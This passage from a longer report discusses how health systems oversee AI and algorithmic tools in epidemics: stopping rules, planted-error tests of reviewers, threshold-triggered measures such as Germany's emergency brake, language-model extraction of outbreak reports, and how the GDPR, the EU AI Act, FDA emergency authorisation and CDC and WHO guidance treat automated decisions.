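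An agreed limit makes it easier to act. Suppose a hospital phones every patient it sent home on the tool's advice, and on average two a week turn out to have needed a bed. If such cases occur independently, six or more will happen by chance in about one week in 60, so a limit of six would stop a sound tool about once a year. If a new variant made the tool dangerous by tripling the average to six, the chance of reaching the limit would be 55 per cent in any one week and 80 per cent within two.

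One person could have the power to stop the tool, while restarting it would require several people to agree. That person needs a deputy for nights and holidays, and must be able to act without asking whoever sold the tool or promised savings from it. Stopping a sound tool once a year does little harm if the staff can work without it for a few days. The University of Michigan's hospital had a committee with the power to stop such tools when it switched off its sepsis model. Hospitals also need to learn what happens to patients after discharge, because otherwise they have no signal to act on.

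### Rehearsing with planted errors

A hospital can also plant mistakes to test whether its reviewers notice them. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and reveals afterwards which images were false.

Planted errors may also help people stay alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Errors are similarly rare for people reviewing a triage tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

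Suppose a hospital plants five wrong ratings among the 200 its reviewers see each day. After 20 days, the reviewers have seen 100 planted errors and caught 40. The hospital now knows that they catch about 40 per cent of such errors, give or take ten percentage points. If it also knows what share of correct ratings they overturn, it can calculate whether the review does more good than harm.

The software has to reveal each planted error before anyone acts on it, because an error that reached a patient could kill. Staff may learn to recognise the false cases, or resent being tricked. Planted errors imitate failures that someone has already thought of, so catching them doesn't show that reviewers would recognise a new virus. A hospital can prepare for a new virus more directly by switching the tool off for a morning and watching how the department copes.

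### Judging in advance

People can also make the judgement before the emergency, by agreeing on a threshold that automatically triggers action once it is reached. Austin's alert system was meant to work this way, and Germany had a stricter version.

In early March 2021, the German federal and state governments agreed on an "emergency brake" to bring back restrictions where there were more than 100 new cases a week per 100,000 people. Several states did not apply it consistently. Parliament then wrote a brake into federal law, which took effect on 23 April. If a district was above 100 for three days in a row, a night curfew and limits on private meetings began two days later. Above 165, schools stopped teaching in person. A measure could end only after the district had been below the threshold for five working days in a row.

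The delay was short compared with the 18 days the Welsh government took to start its firebreak. If a district passed 100 on a Monday, the restrictions began on Friday. If cases were growing by 5 per cent a day, they would have risen by about 22 per cent by then. Parents and shop owners in Germany could also follow the count and anticipate a closure. But seven weeks passed between the March agreement and the federal law, so the rule saved time only once the political argument was over.

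Evaluations could not establish how much the brake reduced infections. National case numbers began to fall at about the time it took effect, but vaccination was also speeding up, testing was expanding and the weather was warming. That May, statisticians at LMU Munich reported no direct connection between the brake and the estimated reproduction number. This is weak evidence that the brake did nothing, because people may have become more careful during the public debate that preceded it. A government-appointed expert committee reported in 2022 that Germany had collected too little data to judge most individual measures, and that the effect of school closures remained an open question. The Federal Constitutional Court had upheld the curfews, contact limits and school closures in November 2021, but it ruled on whether parliament could reasonably adopt them given what it knew at the time, not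 on how well they worked.

Thresholds should in principle make evaluation easier, because a district with 170 cases per 100,000 people is much like one with 160, except that its schools are closed. But states could impose stricter rules than the federal law required, which made the comparison less clear.

A fixed threshold can also remain in force after the assumptions behind it no longer hold. The same law required pupils to take regular tests, which found infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. In a district of 200,000 people, the limit of 165 corresponds to 330 cases a week. If 300 cases would have come to light anyway and school tests reveal another 40, the schools have to close, although no more people are infected than before. Vaccination also changed what the count meant. If it halves the share of cases that end in hospital, 200 cases lead to as many admissions as 100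 did before.

The brake's expiry date, 30 June 2021, limited this problem. In September, parliament made hospital admissions the main indicator instead. An expiry date seems a better safeguard than letting officials suspend the rule whenever they think it no longer fits, because that discretion would bring back the hesitation the rule was meant to prevent. For a fast-changing virus, the date should probably be weeks away rather than months.

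### Software that reads outbreak reports

Software is better suited to collecting facts from outbreak reports than to closing schools, because an expert can correct a wrong entry before anyone acts on it. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes exploratory work in which AI helped to bring together scattered information on outbreaks faster than manual review. The centre still considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

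The Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives*, a report from July 2026, covers its work in this field since early 2024. The centre used language models to extract information from free-text sources such as WHO's Disease Outbreak News and ProMED, which circulates outbreak reports. In the earlier *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025), the facts to extract included the disease, the country, the date and the number of cases and deaths. The centre also built prototypes that use the reports to summarise a health threat.

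The centre leaves final responsibility with people. The July report warns of hallucinations (output that the source does not support), opaque reasoning and slow adaptation to new knowledge. The researchers combined several models to reduce errors. If three models each get 10 per cent of case counts wrong independently, a majority will be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. But if a source is unclear about whether 200 cases are new or cumulative, all three may make the same mistake.

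*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) shows where an expert's checks would be most useful. Its pipeline, built on an open language model, extracted data on outbreaks from scientific papers. It always identified the country correctly, but only about half of its specific locations were right. For Lassa fever, it found all the outbreaks in the reference data, and 83 per cent of those it listed were correct. For Zika, it found 45 per cent, and about half of those it listed were wrong. A ministry could use such output to see which countries are affected, but should confirm the location by phone before sending a team to a particular town.

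Human checking reduces the time that automation saves. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* describes a small randomised trial in Japan in which five experienced reviewers extracted facts from papers on mpox, with or without summaries from a language model. They were 7.9 minutes faster with the summaries, on tasks that took about half an hour. But with only 20 tasks, the 95 per cent interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster.

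Some alert services already combine software with human editors. Boston University and the disease-tracking project HealthMap launched one such service, BEACON, in April 2025. According to the blog post *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026), its AI agents judge the credibility and urgency of reports and draft alerts. Editors review and expand every draft before publication.

### Are the experts ready?

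These arrangements rely on epidemiologists who know how such tools fail. A team led by the Public Health Agency of Canada surveyed people in field epidemiology training programmes, which teach outbreak investigation through practice. CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs* reports that 66 per cent of the 105 respondents used AI in their work, but only about one in five had received any training in it. In the European programme 89 per cent used it, compared with 54 per cent in both the American and Canadian programmes. Fewer than half of the respondents said their institution had a policy or guidelines on AI.

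Most of this use did not directly involve the decisions in the table above. Among those who used AI, 91 per cent used it to find errors in computer code and 75 per cent to write code. An error in code can still distort a case count, and someone who didn't write the code may find it harder to notice. Of the 220 people invited, 115 did not reply. If none of them used AI, the share of users among everyone invited would be 31 per cent instead of 66. But the survey took place in late 2024, so use has probably grown since.

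Public health agencies have begun to offer training. In August, the US CDC published a training resource, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETPs)* (2026). In November, the EU's disease agency, ECDC, and Italy's national health institute trained 40 national experts on Epi+, a platform for detecting health threats that nine pilot countries will start using in 2027, according to ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026). It is right to train people before the tool arrives, and doing so lets trainers show them wrong outputs as well as good ones.

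American health officials also defended human judgement that month, at a meeting that MeriTalk covered. Henry Walke, who directs the CDC's readiness and response office, said that a signal sometimes comes from a doctor who phones about a patient with a link to Central Africa and symptoms of Ebola. Deena Disraelly of the health department said that deciding whether to wake a state or local official at night still depends mainly on human judgement. These accounts describe how officials work but do not show that they judge better than software would. Walke's example does show why an agency needs people to answer the phone, since a doctor may call before there is any data for software to analyse.

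### Which designs has anyone tested?

| Design | In outbreaks | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring uncertain cases | No known trial | In part: the Swedish breast-screening trial used risk scores to assign readers |
| Queues that cannot refuse | QCovid came close, with no known comparison against another design | Nowak's model, on artificial data only |
| Second readers | Compared with investigators' findings in hospital outbreaks | Randomised trial in breast screening |
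| A named person with a switch | Used at the University of Michigan; no known trial | Common in industry |
| Planted errors | No known trial | Long used in airport security |
| Thresholds agreed in advance | Used in Austin and Germany, without a control group | – |

Health departments may have run exercises that they never published. There is even less evidence for more ambitious systems. *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* proposes AI agents that monitor for outbreaks around the clock, assess the risk and recommend measures, with mandatory human oversight. The system is still a concept, so nobody yet knows how often its overseers would catch a bad recommendation.

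### The case for better design instead of override

In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, Santoro argues that choices made before deployment matter more than the power to override a system's decisions. He says that intervening later is often too slow and inconsistent, and that people bring the same biases and gaps in knowledge that the system was meant to correct. If a police dispatch system sends too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods, he would change its data and objectives instead of asking dispatchers to correct each recommendation. When a system fails, he wants investigators to ask why its designers did not anticipate the failure.

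The errors in the vaccine queues at Stanford and in Bavaria support his argument, since a simple test before launch would have exposed both. His argument is also strong for value judgements. If a tool weighs missed patients against needless admissions, the public can debate its single set of weights more easily than the separate choices of many nurses.

Santoro goes further and argues that if cues are systematic enough to guide people, designers can and should build them into the model. A new disease is the hardest case for this claim. In March 2020, doctors began to report that patients with COVID-19 were losing their sense of smell. Nobody building a triage tool in 2019 had a reason to include that cue. Designers could add it once doctors had noticed it, but until they did, patients depended on doctors who were free to disagree with the tool.

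Santoro still wants some human oversight, and asks managers to watch results closely and catch unintended consequences early. Anyone who catches one needs the power to act on it, which a hospital also has to arrange before deployment. The contract for a triage tool could state who may switch it off, on what evidence, and which nurses will immediately take over.

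## What do law and official guidance require, and what do they relax in an emergency?

A hospital can settle these arrangements by contract, but the law also limits how it may use software. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the decisions that software may make about people, and the AI Act will impose duties on the makers and users of triage tools. In an emergency, US law lets regulators authorize medical products on weaker evidence than usual. Health agencies have also published nonbinding advice.

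### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An isolation order that software sends by itself would fall under Article 22, but a school closure would not, because it is not a decision about an individual. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), Article 22 was still the EU's rule in October 2026.

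The rules are stricter for automated decisions based on health data, which require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The GDPR also lets health authorities use such data for medical care and for protection against epidemics, but neither purpose is enough to justify automating a decision. An emergency does not suspend the right under Article 22. To protect public health, a government can restrict that right, but only through legislation, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

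In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign every decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but would not disclose how it had weighted the factors behind it, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

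The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew "strongly" on it. In this case, banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a poor score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not have got an explanation of it, because SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody complains.

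If a company scores everyone who phones an emergency line, and the call handlers refuse an ambulance to almost everyone with a low score, then by the same reasoning the score is probably a decision, and the company would need a law that authorises it. The judgment is less helpful when a hospital runs its own tool, because the hospital makes both the score and the decision. A court would have to ask whether the nurses really take part in the decision.

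How often nurses agree with the tool does not show whether they assess each case themselves, because nurses who follow a good tool 98 per cent of the time may be judging every case or none. Deliberately planting errors in the tool's output could reveal the difference, but neither Article 22 nor the judgment requires a hospital to do this.

### The plan to divert patients in England

In March 2020, the British government announced a COVID-19 Data Store that would combine data on calls to the NHS advice line, test results and hospital occupancy. *‘Leading by Science’ through Covid-19* (Mourby, 2021) examined what officials had published about the store. The officials wrote that the data would help them send equipment where it was most needed and divert patients to the hospitals best able to care for them. An AI company, Faculty, would supply models and simulations. A predicted staff shortage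 at one hospital could therefore have changed where an ambulance took a patient with failing lungs.

The project's data protection assessment, published that June, included a question about whether the processing would lead to a decision about "the data subject" solely by automated means. The answer was "No", without explanation. Mourby points out that this question is narrower than Article 22, which does not require the data to belong to the person affected. A forecast built from other people's records can still change which hospital a patient is sent to.

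It was also unclear who would have overruled a bad prediction. Under guidance from European data regulators, an overseer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and access to all the data. But three NHS bodies shared responsibility for the Data Store, the original plan involved five companies, and the intended users were government officials reading a dashboard.

If software had made these decisions alone, the NHS would have needed a legal basis for using health data in this way. Mourby thinks consent would have been unsuitable. British law at the time let public authorities automate a decision if that was a reasonable way to meet their legal obligations. She considers it debatable, but not impossible, that this rule would have covered the Data Store.

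Mourby's strongest objection is that the right to contest a decision is useless to a patient who cannot breathe. She wants regulators, outside experts and patient representatives to examine such a system before anyone uses it. The section of the assessment for the data regulator's advice was blank, whereas the assessment for the NHS contact-tracing app recorded wide consultation.

She accepts that a national model might allocate beds more accurately and openly than clinicians working under great stress. Her article describes a plan, not a known case of software alone diverting a patient. But she cites comments attributed to the director of AI at NHSX, the health service's technology unit, suggesting that the predictions dramatically affected how the NHS managed critical resources.

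The SCHUFA judgment would support her only in part. In that case, SCHUFA had scored the woman herself, whereas a forecast of free beds does not assess the patient in the ambulance. The Court also ruled after the UK left the EU, so British courts may consider the judgment but need not follow it.

### What changed in Britain in 2026

The UK has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in its version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this change, which took effect on 5 February 2026 under the Act's *Commencement No. 6* regulations (2026).

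| | EU | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When is a decision solely automated? | When nobody takes a real part in it, or when others draw strongly on a score | When there is "no meaningful human involvement" |
| Significant decisions using ordinary personal data | Prohibited, except for a contract, under an authorising law or with explicit consent | Mostly allowed, with safeguards |
| Significant decisions using health data | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest | Only with explicit consent, or if a contract or law requires or authorises them and they serve a substantial public interest |

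The safeguards require an organisation to tell people about such decisions, hear their objections, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

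The law remains nearly as strict as before for a triage tool, which needs health data, but it has become looser for a system that uses only age and occupation, as some vaccine queues did.

The 2025 Act also created a quick legal basis for using personal data in emergencies, including pandemics. ICO's *Emergencies condition* gives the example of a community group that tells the local council which of its members need help while they stay at home. ICO's *What is the recognised legitimate interest basis* classes this basis as a recognised legitimate interest. Article 22B bars organisations that rely on such an interest from letting software alone make significant decisions. A delivery company could use this basis to learn which customers were too ill to shop, but could not let software alone decide who got food, assuming that this counts as a significant decision. Public authorities usually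 rely on their official tasks instead, so the bar restricts charities and companies more than the NHS.

Organisations still have little guidance on what "meaningful" involvement means. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and closed its consultation on 29 May. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described the final guidance as "forthcoming". Since May the ICO has also had a duty to write a code of practice that courts must take into account, but the code will probably not take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A draft ICO impact assessment reports that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. A health department whose officers have 48 seconds per isolation order cannot be sure whether their approval counts as meaningful.

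### Emergency triage under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers the tool itself as well as the use of personal data. Its list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients and prioritizing ambulance calls. In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect many diagnostic and decision-support tools to count as high-risk too.

Under the EU AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must follow the maker's instructions, check that its input data are suitable, monitor the system, keep logs and report serious incidents. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do the job. Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

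Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unusual behaviour, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. A maker could meet much of this with clear displays, a warning and a stop button. But training and warnings have not reliably protected people from automation bias, and Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

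None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Dennstädt and colleagues, writing in June, gave August 2026 as the starting date, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital that installs a triage tool must still comply with the GDPR, and the tool's maker must comply with medical-device law if the tool counts as a medical device.

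The Act also provides for emergencies. Makers must normally complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. Under Article 46, a national authority can allow a system to be used for a limited period before this assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. In the text adopted in 2024, the authority may do so only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements, so the exception relaxes the procedure but not the standard.

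The emergency exception may not save much time for triage software, because its makers, like those of most systems on the high-risk list, assess their own products. If the software is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the emergency exceptions in medical-device law apply instead.

Article 46 also lets civil protection authorities start using a system in an urgent situation and request permission afterwards. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the results, although discarding a ranking of patients does not undo the delays it has already caused.

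### Emergency authorisation in the United States

American law lowers the standard of evidence in an emergency. Once the health secretary declares that the emergency justifies it, the FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation for a drug, vaccine, test or device. The FDA must find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. It must consider data from controlled trials if there are any, but it can authorise a product without them. For ordinary approval, the maker of a new high-risk device must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

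The FDA authorised several machine-learning devices this way during COVID-19. One was CLEWICU, software that predicts which intensive-care patients are about to deteriorate. Another, from Eko, looks for signs of a weak heart in an electrocardiogram. In March 2021 the FDA authorised a Tiger Tech armband that uses light sensors to look for signs in the blood flow that can accompany infection. It was for screening people who had no fever, not for diagnosing COVID-19.

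The FDA's announcement described a test of the armband on 467 people without symptoms, 69 of whom were infected. The device flagged 98.6 per cent of the infected people and cleared 94.5 per cent of the uninfected. It missed one of the 69 infected people, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. In a school of 1,000 pupils with five infections, it would flag about 60 pupils, roughly 55 of them uninfected. That may be acceptable if all 60 get a proper test the same day, but not if they are all sent home for ten days.

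Some of this software later passed an ordinary review. In February 2021 the FDA cleared a version of CLEWICU that predicts when a patient's circulation will become unstable, and in 2024 it cleared a related heart tool from Eko. Neither clearance shows that the emergency versions helped COVID-19 patients. The device authorisations depend on a separate declaration, so they did not automatically end with the American public health emergency in May 2023. A product can therefore stay in use on the lower standard after the public health emergency has ended.

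### Waiting for evidence, or acting without it

In early 2020 the FDA was first too strict about COVID-19 tests and then too lenient. After the emergency declaration in February, laboratories needed authorisation to use their own tests, while many of the test kits the CDC had sent out were faulty. The FDA relaxed this rule on 29 February, after the virus had been spreading for weeks with little testing. In March it let companies sell antibody tests before it had reviewed their accuracy, and many poor ones reached the market. It tightened the policy in May. Two FDA officials, Shuren and Stenzel (2021), acknowledged in *The FDA's Experience with Covid-19 Antibody Tests* that the March policy was flawed.

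Suppose a new triage tool has a 70 per cent chance of preventing two deaths a day across a region and a 30 per cent chance of causing three a day. A small trial would show which it does in 30 days, and the epidemic will last another 300 days after the trial.

| Choice | Expected number of deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Use the tool everywhere at once and never compare results | 330 × (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3) = 165 |
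| Wait for the trial, then use the tool only if it is good | 300 × 0.7 × 2 = 420 |
| Use it at once in half the hospitals, chosen at random, then everywhere if it is good | 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 420 ≈ 428 |

Waiting a month before using the tool everywhere would lead to 15 more deaths on average. But never finding out whether the tool works would do far more harm, because a bad tool would stay in use for another 300 days. The balance changes if the epidemic is almost over or the tool is very likely to be good. In a long epidemic, the strongest case is for an emergency authorisation that requires the maker to compare results from the first day and ends if the maker fails to do so.

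### Advice from the CDC, WHO and doctors

The CDC published its first AI strategy in March 2026, according to the Network for Public Health Law. CDC's *AI Strategy* covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030 and has four aims: faster adoption, stronger governance and public trust, better data platforms, and a trained workforce. It also promises that controls on outside AI systems will be "proportionate" to risk. The strategy is a plan, but it names laws that bind the agency, such as the Privacy Act and the federal law on information security. These laws protect people's data but do not limit how often a model may be wrong.

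The strategy also cites a White House memorandum, M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it and provide human oversight. Health uses can count as high-impact. The memorandum does not apply to state and local health departments, which make many of the decisions in an outbreak.

CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* advises these departments on research agents, which search the web and compile reports largely by themselves. It recommends the agents for some tasks and warns against using them for others.

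| Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|
| Comparing policies across states | Interpreting laws or issuing clinical guidance |
| Summarising public information quickly | Calculating disease rates or modelling outbreak scenarios |
| Drafting health advisories and briefings | Work that needs patient records or surveillance databases |
| Tasks whose results an expert will check | Deadlines too tight for an expert to check the results |

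The warning about deadlines is sensible, but it rules out many of the times in an outbreak when officials would most want help. The CDC also wants a qualified reviewer to verify sources, facts and conclusions, and a person to be accountable for the final product. One of its sample prompts contradicts the advice by having the software decide whether the CDC may legally agree to a contract's terms.

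The recommendations come from an internal evaluation in 2025. Travis Hoppe, the CDC's acting chief AI officer, told FedScoop that the evaluation had found many places where the tool worked and others where it fell short. The guidance gives no error rates, so a health department cannot tell how much checking a report needs. A companion guide, CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health*, advises departments to write their own lists of permitted and prohibited uses.

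WHO's advice is broader. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) sets out six principles, including that people should remain in control of medical decisions and that someone should be accountable when a tool does harm. The more practical *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) recommends that developers document a tool's intended use, test it on data from outside the original source, monitor it after release, and provide stronger evidence for riskier tools. Such testing would have exposed flaws in many of the COVID-19 imaging models, but WHO cannot require countries or companies to do it.

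Some doctors consider current rules and guidance inadequate. In a 2026 commentary in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue that health systems cannot responsibly adopt industry-driven AI in its current state. According to CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, they object that agencies are deploying tools while validation standards and safeguards remain fragmented. For instance, a chatbot that advises people on symptoms or vaccines may have been trained on preliminary or outdated evidence.

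Adirim and Molten want tools validated for each population they will serve, with community involvement and safeguards suited to each group. Separate validation can reveal a high error rate among, say, pregnant patients that a good average would hide, but it would be slow in a new epidemic, when small groups contribute few cases. Their conclusion goes too far if it covers every use, since a program that drafts a summary for an expert to check needs much less validation than one that sends patients home.

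### Does any rule set a limit on harm?

None of these rules sets a number like the 1 in 1,000 in the triage tool's guarantee. They differ in how close they come.

| Rule | Binding? | What it requires about errors |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | National laws that authorise automated decisions must ensure that "the risk of errors is minimised" |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | No error rate; people can contest a decision |
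| EU AI Act | Yes, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Makers test against thresholds set in advance and declare the system's accuracy |
| US emergency authorisation | Yes, for makers | Evidence that the product may be effective and that benefits outweigh risks |
| M-25-21 | Yes, for federal agencies | Testing and monitoring, with no common limit |
| CDC and WHO guidance | No | Expert review, validation and monitoring |

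The phrase about minimising errors comes from the GDPR's preamble, and the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated it in the SCHUFA case. It is weaker than it sounds, because a company that has done everything it reasonably can to reduce errors might still have a tool that is wrong one time in ten.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a numerical safety limit. Article 9 requires makers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The maker of a triage tool would therefore have to choose a limit, such as one death in 100 low-risk patients or one in 1,000, because the Act does not set one. The maker makes the first judgement, but authorities can challenge a bad choice.

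Lawmakers have good reason not to set a single limit on risk, because the tolerable risk depends on how well staff would do without the tool, and that changes during a surge. But they could require makers and hospitals to publish the limit they have chosen, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it lapses. Green proposes similar rules for public agencies, which would have to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works and obtain public approval before using it. In an emergency, there may be no time for public approval, but a temporary authorisation could still state the limit and name the person who must withdraw the tool if its risk exceeds that limit.
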